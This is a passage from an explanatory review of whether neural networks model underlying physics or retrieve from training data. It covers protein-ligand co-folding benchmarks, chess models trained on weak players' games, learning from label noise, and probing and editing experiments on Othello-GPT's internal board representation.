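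Masters and colleagues suggest that this happens because replacing a few amino acids hardly affects the search for related proteins, so the network receives practically the same alignment as before. It also receives the altered sequence, but seems to give the related proteins more weight. The researchers did not make the altered proteins in a laboratory, so they relied on simulations and chemical reasoning for the correct answers.

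The systems responded better to some changes in the ligand. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups one at a time to glucose, which weakens its binding to the enzyme glucose dehydrogenase. AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the sugar out of its pocket, Boltz-1 responded more slowly, and Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues count Chai-1's response as expected, but in their own simulations the sugar was still bound 81 per cent of the time after one methyl group and 6 per cent after two, so Chai-1 reacted too early. In another test, they replaced ATP's negatively charged part with positively charged groups, which the site should repel. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 partly moved the molecule once it had three positive charges, and the other two systems hardly moved it. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 thus seem to have learned something about electrical repulsion, but the familiar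 pocket had more influence on their predictions.

### Accuracy and similarity to the training set

Škrinjar and colleagues tested four systems on unaltered complexes. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, consists of the 2,600 structures mentioned above, all released after the systems' training cutoff of September 2021. For each complex, they looked for the most similar training example. Their similarity score multiplies the share of the pocket that the two proteins have in common by the overlap between the two ligands in shape and chemical features. The score is therefore low if either the pocket or the ligand pose differs greatly from the training example's.

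A prediction counted as a success only if the ligand was within 2 ångströms of its true position and its distances from the surrounding protein were also accurate. A system that retrieves patterns from its training data should become less accurate as complexes become less similar to that data, while one that models the physics should not, unless the unfamiliar complexes are harder for physical reasons.

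Accuracy fell steadily for all four systems. To check whether the unfamiliar complexes were harder, the researchers gave a physics-based docking program the true shape of each protein and the location of its pocket. The program did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes, so physical difficulty does not explain the fall. Because the docking program received information that the networks had to predict, these results are not a fair comparison of physics and deep learning.

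Škrinjar and colleagues also built a retrieval baseline. It took the most similar training complex, modelled the new protein on that template and copied the old ligand's position, with small adjustments to remove clashes. On the complexes most similar to the training data, the baseline came close to AlphaFold 3's performance, especially when only the ligand's position counted. It had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers used the true answer to choose the template. This result shows that the training set contained enough information for a retriever to do well, but not that AlphaFold 3 works the same way.

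One example suggests that the systems copied directly from their training data. The chemical description of a ligand specified its handedness, but all four systems gave part of it the wrong handedness, perhaps because this matched the shape of a group in the closest training structure.

Another result suggests that the systems do more than copy. Most successes on unfamiliar complexes involved ligands with over 100 close analogues in the training set, such as the helper molecules that many enzymes use. The systems had been trained on these ligands in a variety of pockets and could apparently place them in new ones. Drug-like molecules seldom appear in so many pockets, so a network has little chance to learn how they behave independently of a particular protein.

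### A learned energy function

The strongest case that these networks learn physics comes from predicting protein shapes. A protein generally folds into the shape with the lowest free energy. Predicting that shape from physics requires a function that gives the energy of any candidate shape and a way to search an enormous number of them. In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) argue that AlphaFold 2, the predecessor of AlphaFold 3, learned an approximate energy function and needs the alignment mainly to find the right region to search.

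They tested this with decoys, which are candidate structures of varying accuracy. AlphaFold 2 can accept the structure of a related protein as a template, so they removed each decoy's sequence and most of its side chains, then entered the decoy as a template without an alignment. They scored each decoy by multiplying two of the network's confidence scores by the similarity between the decoy and the network's output.

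This score's rank correlation with the decoys' true accuracy averaged 0.925 across 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. The average was 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network designed to assess structures, and 0.760 for the Rosetta program's hand-designed energy function.

AlphaFold 2's training data may have included some of these proteins, but the model could not simply reproduce their structures from their sequences. Without an alignment or a template, its predictions had an average similarity of only 0.408 to the true structures, where 1 is a perfect match. The method also outperformed the specialised entries in the candidate-ranking part of the CASP14 contest, which used a new set of proteins.

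Roney and Ovchinnikov's design experiment counts against the objection that AlphaFold 2 only recognises badly built proteins, whatever their sequence. They gave the network the backbone of a known protein and searched for a sequence that it scored as a good fit. On average, 29.1 per cent of the resulting amino acids matched the natural sequence, compared with 5 per cent for random choice among the 20 amino acids. The network had therefore learned which sequences suit which shapes. Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" loosely, for a score that is best near the true structure, so their result does not show that AlphaFold 2 can calculate physical energies.

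Correct predictions for proteins unlike those in nature would be stronger evidence against retrieval. Researchers have used neural networks to design proteins that bear little resemblance to known ones, and some of these folded as predicted in the laboratory. The networks could not have retrieved these structures whole, but they could have assembled them from familiar parts. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, by Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), notes that design methods based on AlphaFold also produce sequences that look well folded in computer predictions but fail in the laboratory.

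*In silico evolution of globular protein folds from random sequences* describes a fold that evolved in a computer simulation and was absent from the natural proteins examined. AlphaFold 3's average confidence in its prediction for one protein with this fold rose from 41.6 to 95.9 out of 100 when it was given an alignment of the protein's simulated relatives. Those relatives never existed in nature, so the network could use the alignment without having been trained on the family. The protein was not made in a laboratory, and high confidence does not prove that the predicted shape is right.

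### When the sequence changes but the shape does not

If AlphaFold 3 inherited its predecessor's ability to assess how well a sequence fits a shape, its predictions should change when the sequence no longer fits. Feldman and colleagues tested this on 200 proteins by replacing 5 to 70 per cent of their amino acids with disruptive substitutes. With 40 per cent replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold, on average, for single-chain proteins. This was equally true of proteins with and without close relatives in its training set, so memory of the particular protein cannot fully explain the result.

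ESMFold, which uses no alignment, changed its predictions much more at the same level of damage. This fits Masters and colleagues' explanation for the altered binding sites. Roney and Ovchinnikov had removed the alignment, so the network had to score the sequence and shape directly. In normal use, an alignment of undamaged related sequences may override that score. AlphaFold 3 also differs from AlphaFold 2 in design and may have learned a weaker version of the scoring function.

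### Motifs in protein language models

ESMFold gets its evolutionary information from ESM-2, a language model trained to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences, without using alignments or structures. *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) compares three explanations for how ESM-2 still supports accurate predictions of shape: it learned the physics of folding, it stored a separate pattern for each protein family, or it stored smaller patterns for pairs of interacting segments.

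A common error by protein structure models suggests that they have not learned the physics of folding. Cells sometimes make shortened versions of a protein that lack part of its core. ESMFold, OmegaFold and AlphaFold 2 generally predicted that the remaining part would keep the shape it has in the full protein. For a version of myoglobin without two of its helices, AlphaFold 2's prediction differed from the matching part of the full structure by only 0.49 ångströms. That shape would expose water-repelling amino acids that the missing helices normally cover, so the fragment is more likely to unfold. However, Zhang and colleagues had no experimental structures of the shortened proteins to confirm this.

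To distinguish the other two explanations, the researchers hid all of a protein's sequence except two segments of 11 amino acids that touch when the protein folds. They then revealed more of the sequence and recorded when a predictor built on ESM-2 detected the contact. Revealing the amino acids next to the segments was about three times as effective as revealing the same number at random. The prediction often changed suddenly. In one bacterial protein, the predictor missed a contact with 13 neighbours visible on each segment's outer side and found it with 14. Local motifs were evidently enough to predict contacts, although the model may also have learned whole folds.

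The size of ESM-2 models fits this explanation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that storing every pairwise relationship for 20,000 protein families would take about 261 billion numbers. Storing only the relationships between each amino acid and a few neighbours or contacts would take about 4 billion, close to the size at which ESM-2 models stop improving much.

Zhang and colleagues describe the process as looking up segment pairings, which is a form of retrieval. But the stored patterns can combine in proteins outside the model's training data, and they reflect a real property of proteins, because contacts between amino acids are one reason positions vary together. ESM-2 therefore has a partial model of which parts of a protein depend on each other. The shortened proteins show that it can identify two helices as belonging together without representing what happens to one when the other is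 missing.

### Newer systems and retests

More data has not solved the problem with ligands so far. Boltz-2 was trained on structures released up to June 2023, over 25,000 more than Boltz-1. Škrinjar and colleagues found that the added structures made more of the test complexes familiar but did not noticeably improve accuracy on those that remained unfamiliar. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* reports a similar pattern in distinguishing molecules that bind from those that do not. Boltz-2 did better at this when the binding molecules resembled compounds in a database that supplied much of its training data.

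Isomorphic Labs (2026) says that its Drug Design Engine, IsoDDE, is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the least familiar complexes in Runs N' Poses. It also says that IsoDDE located a recently discovered pocket on the protein cereblon from the sequence alone. If outside researchers confirm the benchmark result, it will show that the weakness on unfamiliar ligands is not inherent in deep learning. However, Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, an online version of the benchmark, lists only 76 complexes in the hardest category. IsoDDE may also still fail on many of them, because AlphaFold 3's success rate there is low.

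Other recent work finds that co-folding systems contain useful knowledge but still make familiar errors. *zPocket* (2026) trained a small predictor to find pockets from these systems' internal features, and it beat baselines on a test set of previously unrecorded pockets. *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models* tested several systems on zovegalisib, a drug that binds outside the usual ATP site of its target. Every system put the drug in the ATP site, about 16 ångströms from its true position.

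In *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, Hasyim (2026) sampled the range of shapes that Boltz-2 can generate, including rare ones. The shapes changed in physically reasonable ways but were biased towards states close to the crystal structures in the training data. Hasyim takes this as evidence of both learned physics and memorisation.

None of these results shows whether newer systems handle altered binding sites better. Isomorphic Labs' announcement reports no such test, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of Masters and colleagues' experiment on 2026 systems. Better accuracy on unfamiliar complexes would not answer the question, because a system could place new ligands well and still fail to account for damage to a familiar pocket.

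AlphaFold 3's errors in Runs N' Poses were mostly in the ligand. It predicted the local shape of the pocket accurately in 92 per cent of cases, and in 87 per cent when each group of similar complexes counted once. Many of these proteins had relatives in the training set, but AlphaFold 2 had already done well in CASP14 on proteins without a reliable template. Škrinjar and colleagues attribute that success to the evolutionary information in billions of protein sequences, and no comparable record exists for how drug-like molecules bind. AlphaFold 3 can therefore generalise well to a new protein while placing the ligand as if it were one from the training set.

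## Chess learned from weak players

Chess is convenient for testing whether a system must repeat the errors in its training data, because beginners make many mistakes, ratings measure how weak they are, and a strong chess program can judge every move. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a network trained only on beginners' games can sometimes play better than those beginners, which would be impossible if errors always carried over. The paper uses "transcendence" to mean that a model outperforms every person who produced its training data.

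### Three networks with rating ceilings

The games came from Lichess, a free chess website where players' ratings rise when they win and fall when they lose. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) gives the average rating there as 1525, with 5 per cent of players below 1000. Zhang and colleagues started from about a billion games played in 2023 and trained three networks, using only games between players rated up to 1000 for the first, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third.

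Each ChessFormer network was a transformer with 50 million weights. It learned to predict the next character in written records of games, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The records included the moves and the result but not the players' ratings. Nobody gave the network the rules or a picture of the board, so it had to play from the moves alone.

To measure playing strength, the researchers had each network play 100 games against the chess program Stockfish at each of three levels. They had already estimated Lichess ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142 for these levels by having Stockfish play other programs on the site. If a network failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, it lost the game.

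The networks with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. They did so only at a low "temperature", a setting that makes a network favour its most probable moves. The network with a ceiling of 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from at any temperature.

A 500-point gap is large: under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95 per cent against one rated 1000. But 1500 is about average for Lichess, so a network trained on beginners' games had reached an ordinary club level, far below the strongest programs.

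### Temperature and majority voting

A trained network gives each possible move a probability. At a temperature of 1, the program picks moves with exactly those probabilities. At temperature T, it raises each probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p<sub>i</sub><sup>1/T</sup> / Σ p<sub>j</sub><sup>1/T</sup>.

When T is small, the power is large, which magnifies any lead the most probable move has over the others. As T approaches zero, the program always picks the most probable move. The proofs in *Transcendence* use a slightly different formula with the same limit.

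A network that imitates many players well gives each move a probability close to the share of players who would choose it. Always picking the most probable move is like holding a vote. Zhang and Malach (2024), in *Transcendence*, a blog post about the research, compare this to a novice playing in front of an auditorium full of 1000-rated players, who all shout a move while he plays the one he hears most. Most of them will blunder at some point, but seldom all at the same moment.

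Suppose 40 per cent of players find the good move in a position, and 20 per cent choose each of three blunders. At T = 0.1, the program raises each probability to the tenth power. The good move gets 0.4<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.000105 and each blunder gets 0.2<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.0000001. The program therefore plays the good move 99.7 per cent of the time, even though most players blunder, because their blunders are split among three moves.

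If instead 50 per cent of players make the same blunder, 30 per cent find the good move and 20 per cent choose something else, the same calculation favours the blunder because it is the most common move. At T = 0.1, the program plays the good move only 0.6 per cent of the time, far less often than the players do.

| Temperature | Good move played when blunders are scattered | Good move played when players share a blunder |
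|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.6% |

Low temperature therefore removes independent errors and makes shared ones worse. Its overall effect depends on how often each kind of error occurs. ChessFormer generates its moves one character at a time, so it only approximates a vote on whole moves. If the three scattered blunders were all knight moves and the good move was a queen move, 60 per cent of players would have written "N" first, and the network would probably choose a knight move.

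On average, the network played better at a low temperature. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to analyse 100 games played by the network with a ceiling of 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent, and raised its average chance of winning after a move from 37.8 to just under 40 per cent. Much of this improvement came from large gains in a small number of positions, which is the expected result if the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders.

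### Conditions for beating every player

Zhang and colleagues also worked out when transcendence is possible in principle. They assume that k players all face the same positions and that the network learns from unlimited data. If f<sub>i</sub>(y|x) is the probability that player i chooses move y in position x, the network learns the average,

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f<sub>i</sub>(y|x).

At a temperature of 1, the network's expected score is the average of the players' expected scores, so it cannot exceed the best player's. Under these assumptions, transcendence requires a lower temperature. It is possible at a low enough temperature if and only if always choosing the most probable move would give a higher expected score than the best player's.

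Zhang and colleagues prove that two kinds of data meet this condition. One comes from a single player who usually chooses the best move but sometimes picks a move at random. The other comes from several specialists, each perfect in some positions and random in the rest, provided the test includes positions from more than one speciality. Strictly, only the errors must vary, though the researchers describe varied players as necessary for transcendence in practice. One player is enough if that player's errors are random, and adding players who all make the same errors doesn't help.

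The paper attributes the third network's failure to improve to a lack of variety in its training games. In common positions, people's choices of move became less varied as the rating ceiling rose. By the paper's account, a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 does not play like a 2000 who makes random errors. The evidence for this is thin, because it rests on three networks and the measure of variety does not distinguish agreement on good moves from agreement on bad ones. All three networks also ended up near 1500, so the limit may have been how well a small network can play without seeing the board.

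An earlier project gives some support to that alternative. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's paper presents Maia, a set of nine networks that predict human moves. Each was trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in a narrow band of ratings. Maia receives the board position and always plays the move it predicts is most likely, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the version trained on players rated about 1100 had a Lichess rating of 1487 in fast games. Zhang and Malach name this result as their main inspiration. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues say in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every version plays above the level of its training games, which goes up to 1900. If so, players rated 1500 and above still make enough independent errors for a vote to help.

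### Blunders that players share

Anderson and colleagues compare playing Maia to playing a committee of people with the same rating, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. But they add that Maia still makes many human-like blunders. In one example, pushing a pawn to b6 is tempting but wrong, and the Maia networks predict that people keep playing it until they reach a rating of around 1500. A network trained on weaker players and set to choose the most likely move will make this mistake, as in the worked example with the shared blunder.

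Many chess errors are partly shared, and some positions evidently mislead many players. Even when a person makes a terrible blunder, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a network to predict whether more than 10 per cent of players would blunder in a given common position. It was right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

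Stronger players can fall into these traps too. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) examined endgames with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out perfect play. Stronger players generally blundered less, but in a few common positions the blunder rate rose with rating, even though the player to move had a forced win. A network trained on stronger players could do worse in such a position than one trained on weaker players, though a vote would fail only if a blunder became the most popular choice.

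### Image classifiers and random labels

Researchers had seen a similar effect in image recognition several years earlier. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on images whose labels were mostly wrong. Their best network still recognised about 91 per cent of new handwritten digits after training on 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. Networks also did well on two harder collections of photographs. On CIFAR-10, with ten random labels for each correct one, accuracy was 85 per cent. On ImageNet, with five, the right answer was among the network's top five guesses 70 per cent of the time.

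The digits result is possible because the correct label is still slightly more common than any other. Out of 101 labels for images of a seven, one correct and 100 random, about 11 are "seven", because some random labels are right by chance. Each of the nine wrong digits gets about 10. A network can detect this small difference with enough data. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the adjustments caused by random labels roughly cancel out during training, while those caused by correct labels add up. More noise required more data. To reach 90 per cent accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when random labels outnumbered them ten to one, and about 10,000 at fifty to one.

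The researchers also tried uneven noise, with one wrong digit more common than the others. Accuracy hardly changed until that digit became almost as common as the correct one. The same condition applied in the chess example, where the good move had to remain more common than each blunder.

Even this uneven noise was easier to learn from than many real errors. The chance of a wrong label depended on the digit but not on the particular image, so a neat seven was as likely to be mislabelled as a messy seven. People are more likely to mislabel the messy seven, perhaps as a one. If most annotators read a certain style of seven as a one, the wrong label becomes the most common label for that style, and more data of the same kind will only make the network more certain of it.

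Later theory confirmed the result for evenly spread noise but not for systematic errors. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022), Priebe, Huang and colleagues consider noise that is equally likely to turn the correct label into any of the wrong ones. They prove that, given unlimited data, certain networks can become as accurate as possible if the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of possible labels. For ten digits, this limit is 90 per cent, beyond which the correct label is no longer the most common. For other kinds of noise, such as the copied errors in UniProt's enzyme labels, they only conjecture that methods which use noisy labels and correct for the noise will do better than methods which ignore those labels.

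### Choosing between experts and combining them

A majority vote doesn't help when most people share a misconception, but a network may still learn the right answer from the few who know better. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outperform its sources. Denoising is the vote described above. In selection, the model follows different experts on different subjects. In generalisation, it combines what several experts know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

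They tested each in an invented world, where simulated experts wrote short texts about fictional people and places, so the models could not have learned the facts anywhere else. In the denoising test, each of 100 experts was right on only 20 per cent of the facts, and their errors were independent. After training on these texts, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to that of the experts.

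Selection works if people write more about what they know. Suppose 90 people share a misconception and 10 specialists know the truth. If each writes one sentence on the subject, the misconception wins by 90 to 10. If each specialist writes 20 sentences and everyone else still writes one, the truth wins by 200 to 90. Abreu and colleagues state this as a condition for two experts, a and b:

E[(r<sub>a</sub> − r<sub>b</sub>)(g<sub>a</sub> − g<sub>b</sub>)] > 0.

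Here r is each expert's performance on a question, g is each expert's share of the training examples on that question, and E is the average over all test questions. The condition is that the better expert on a question tends to supply more of the training examples on it. This is necessary, but not sufficient, for a model to beat both experts without lowering the temperature.

In the experiment, each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts. With enough experts, the model still reached near-perfect accuracy. It did better the more closely experts kept to their own subjects, whereas people on the internet often write at length about things they misunderstand. The experiment also did not vary how many experts repeated the same mistake, so it does not directly test Abreu and colleagues' claim that selection is an answer to shared misconceptions.

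To test generalisation, the questions required combining two facts from different experts. For example, one expert might know the town where a painter was born, and another might know who the town's mayor was. A version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with about a billion weights learned almost all the single facts and was trained on 80,000 worked combinations, each drawn from one expert's knowledge. It then answered 34 per cent of the questions that combined different experts' knowledge correctly. Shortcuts based on which names and relations often occur together would have scored 20 per cent. More varied wording in the training texts raised the model's score to 37 per cent.

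The model did much better, at over 60 per cent, when it could write down the intermediate fact before answering. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the task back into selection, because the model only has to recall one expert's fact and then another's. The 14-point gain over the shortcuts is therefore better evidence that the model combines knowledge internally, but it is modest given that the model already knew nearly all the separate facts.

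### Variety in more recent experiments

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) supports the distinction between independent and shared errors in another setting. It describes a program that learned to combine the answers of 15 language models. The program gave more weight to models whose errors differed from the others' (correlation 0.48), while a model's accuracy was almost unrelated to its weight (correlation −0.08). The paper also warns that more disagreement does not always make a group more accurate, and cites forecasting data in which the opposite was true.

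*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found no benefit from letting three copies of the same model discuss a question, compared with pooling their separate answers. A group also could not beat its best member when that member was consistently better and the group shared its biases. The copies' errors are not independent, so discussion can correct little.

Random variation is not a substitute for varied sources either. In *CrowdMAPS* (2026), researchers trained robots on several actions that different people had suggested for the same moment in a task. They then replaced most of these suggestions with random variations on a single action, which were spread about as widely but did not add another person's judgment. The random variations did not reproduce the benefit of the people's suggestions. With them, the robot's success rate fell as the number of training episodes grew,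 from 88 to 52 per cent on an insertion task and from 60 to 24 per cent on a sorting task.

Some methods estimate how reliable each source is. *REALM* (2026) adapts language models using noisy labels and estimates each annotator's expertise from only the labels and the annotators' identities. It treats each label as a mixture of the correct answer and a random guess. That assumption fits careless annotators better than annotators who have all learned the same wrong answer, because shared errors could look like expertise.

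### Voting as a form of retrieval

ChessFormer shows that a system need not repeat the errors in its training data. Two of the networks trained only on games by weak players, without corrections, and still played better than anyone in the data. The good moves were already in those games, mixed with scattered bad ones, so the networks needed no outside information.

The experiment does not disprove the claim that such systems only retrieve. A program could store every position in the training games and choose the move that people played most often in each. This would be retrieval by frequency, and it could also avoid the players' independent errors. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts or reason in new ways.

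But a simple table of positions could not have played the whole game, because most positions after about 15 moves are new and have no stored votes. The network must have carried over what it learned from other positions, either by matching similar-looking sequences of moves or by keeping track of where the pieces were. A nearest-neighbour program that took its votes from the most similar training positions would have been a useful baseline, but the researchers compared ChessFormer only with the players it learned from and with itself at other temperatures.

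The researchers drew a two-dimensional map of the network's internal activity during games. Positions in which one side was clearly winning tended to lie close together, although the network had never received an evaluation of a position. It had therefore learned something about the state of the game beyond the last few characters. But the researchers did not change this activity to see whether the moves changed too, so the map cannot show that ChessFormer used a representation of the board to choose its moves.

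## A board representation in a model trained on Othello moves

The ChessFormer study did not include an intervention, but researchers had already done one on a network trained on Othello, a simpler game. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then flip to that colour.

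Othello is a good test of whether a network can reconstruct something that is not stated in its training data. The data are lists of the squares played in each game, such as "E3, D3, C5", and the domain is the board and the rules that change it. The lists leave out the board, the colours and the rules, but anyone who knows the rules can work out the exact position after every move. Unlike enzyme labels or beginners' chess, the lists contain no mistakes, so this case cannot show whether a network repeats errors.

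### Training on random games

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game. It has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square where a player can place a disc. The researchers did not build in the fact that B4 is next to C4 or that two players alternate. They trained one version on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 games from human championships.

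On games held out from training, the top prediction of the model trained on random games was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the model trained on championship games and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network had memorised games by withholding a quarter of all possible games from training. Othello has only four possible opening moves, and they trained a new network on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. This rules out a lookup table of whole games, but not heuristics, because small groups of discs look much the same whichever move opened the game.

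### Reading the board with probes

At each layer, Othello-GPT represents the game so far as a list of 512 numbers. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from these numbers whether a given square was black, white or empty. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time.

The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4 per cent of the time on the random-games network, not much better than 26.7 per cent on an untrained one. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, had an error rate of 1.7 per cent at the seventh layer of the random-games network, compared with 26.2 per cent at that layer of the untrained one. Their lowest error rate at any layer of the championship network was 9.4 per cent.

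Melanie Mitchell was not convinced by this result because, as she explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), Othello-GPT's activity might only be a compressed copy of the list of moves, from which a powerful probe could work out the board. The same kind of probe failed on an untrained network, which partly answers this objection. But training might have made the list of moves easier to read without making the network compute the board.

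Even if a network computes the board, it may choose its moves in some other way. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found an example in the smallest Othello networks they trained, which had a single layer but still chose legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. A probe could read most of the board from these networks, but changing the board information there did not change the predicted moves accordingly.

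### Editing one square

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT uses its internal board by changing it one square at a time:

1. They give the network an unfinished game and record its predictions. The probe reports, for example, a white disc on E6.
2. They work out which moves would be legal if that disc were black and the rest of the board stayed the same.
3. At the fourth layer, they adjust the numbers for the latest move in small steps until the probe reports a black disc. Each step replaces the list of numbers x with x − α ∂L/∂x, where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board and α sets the size of the step. Training uses the same method to adjust a network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and only the activity changes.
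4. They let the network compute the next layer. This layer also draws on unedited activity from earlier moves, which can partly restore the white disc, so they edit again and continue in this way to the last layer.
5. They compare the new predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

After the edit, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. If the network did not use the information that the probe had found, the edit would have changed the probe's reading but not the moves, or would have disrupted the moves at random. For a board with N legal moves, the researchers took the network's top N predictions and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Across 1,000 positions the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they judged the unedited predictions against the altered board. Each illegal move takes the place of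 a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means that an average of 0.12 requires at least 94 per cent of the edits to have given a perfect set of moves.

The researchers also edited the network's activity to represent 1,000 boards that cannot occur in legal play. The average error was 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the edit. No training game could have contained these boards, so the network could not have retrieved its answers from a game with the same board. It could still have recognised familiar arrangements in parts of the board.

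Li and colleagues also edited each square in turn to see which ones affected a particular prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. Many other squares mattered in the network trained on championship games, as expected if it had learned to predict strong players, who consider more than whether a move is legal.

### Mine and yours

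Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that linear probes work well if they classify each square as "mine", "yours" or empty from the point of view of the player to move. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and this description makes the rule for a legal move the same for both. Linear probes for black, white and empty were at most 75 per cent accurate, but probes for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6 per cent. Choosing the most common colour for each square at that stage of the game gave 61.8 per cent.

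Disc colours are harder to read because "mine" means black on Black's turns and white on White's. A probe for colour has to reverse its reading of "mine" every other turn, which a single weighted sum cannot do.

This discovery also made editing much simpler. For each square and each state, the linear probe supplies a list of 512 numbers, v. To turn one of the opponent's discs into "mine", the researchers replace x with

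x + αv

at every layer, where α sets the strength of the edit. This gave an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. When they erased a disc instead, the average was 0.02.

These results largely answer Mitchell's objection, because a linear probe is too simple to compute the board from a list of moves. She reports that she and collaborators tried to disprove Nanda and colleagues' claims and failed.

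Othello-GPT seems to combine its board representation with shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, it often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler clues may be enough by then because few squares are empty and more of those are legal moves. But editing the board representation still changed late-game predictions correctly, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99.

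### A board computed by local rules

In mid-2024, students Nanda was mentoring in a research training programme investigated how Othello-GPT computes the state of the board from a list of moves. They concluded that it probably combines many rules, each covering a small part of the board, rather than using a single general procedure.

They traced one such rule to a single unit, or artificial neuron. If a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the unit pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This is right if B4 and C4 held the opponent's discs and D4 held one of the player's own, because the move at A4 trapped the opponent's two discs and flipped them. But if D4 was empty instead, and the player took A4 to trap a disc in column A, nothing in row 4 flips and the rule is wrong about all three squares.

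Other rules in later layers usually correct such mistakes. The unit covers only this part of row 4, so the network needs other units for the same situation elsewhere. A person would need only the general rule, which is to look in every direction from the new disc and flip any discs it traps.

The students found something similar in how the network chooses moves. In Othello, there are 1,036 arrangements of discs that each make a particular move legal. About three-quarters of them belong to a small group that a single unit detected almost perfectly. Disabling one of these units before the final layer lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5 per cent on average, which suggests that many units contribute to each prediction.

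The students called their report interim and could not rule out that the network also contains a compact general procedure. Mitchell noted in 2025 that, as far as she knew, the report had not been peer-reviewed.

### Whether many rules can form a model

Mitchell compares Othello-GPT with Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well without a simple underlying law. A collection of local rules gives mostly accurate predictions, but she points out that it cannot easily adapt to a new situation, such as a 10×10 board. Testing the network on that board would require some changes to it, because its vocabulary covers only 60 squares. A fair test would add the new squares to the vocabulary and measure how much further training the network needed.

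The design of a transformer partly explains the local rules. A person updates the board after each move, but Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need one layer per move, up to 60, to do this. Othello-GPT has only eight, so it must do much of the work in parallel. Even a compact program for finding legal moves would look like hundreds of separate local checks if it examined every square and direction at once. Local rules are therefore compatible with a general procedure if they all follow the same template, but the students' examples do not show whether Othello-GPT's rules do.

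The finding is also consistent with the editing experiments, in which Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses its board representation. The students studied how the network computes that representation. Unreliable rules can together produce an accurate board, which the network then uses to choose its moves. Whether this is a world model depends on whether the term requires compact rules.

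### A proposed definition

Three authors of the original Othello paper later tried to make the term precise. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use a robot vacuum cleaner as an example. The world is a living room, the input is a camera image, and the world model is the robot's position on a simple floor plan. In general, let Z be a network's internal activity and M a simplified description of the world. The network contains M if a simple function g gives

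g(Z) = M.

They add further conditions to exclude trivial cases. The table applies the main ones to Othello-GPT.

| Condition | Requirement | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Simple readout | A simple function, such as a linear probe, recovers M from the activity | Met: up to 99.6% accuracy |
| Learned | No equally simple function recovers M from the input | Met for whose disc is on a square, but the list of moves already shows which squares are occupied |
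| Emergent | No equally simple function recovers M from the output | Probably met: the output gives possible moves, not the discs on the board |
| Causal | M determines some aspect of the output, so changing M changes that aspect predictably | Met: edits to single squares change the moves as expected |

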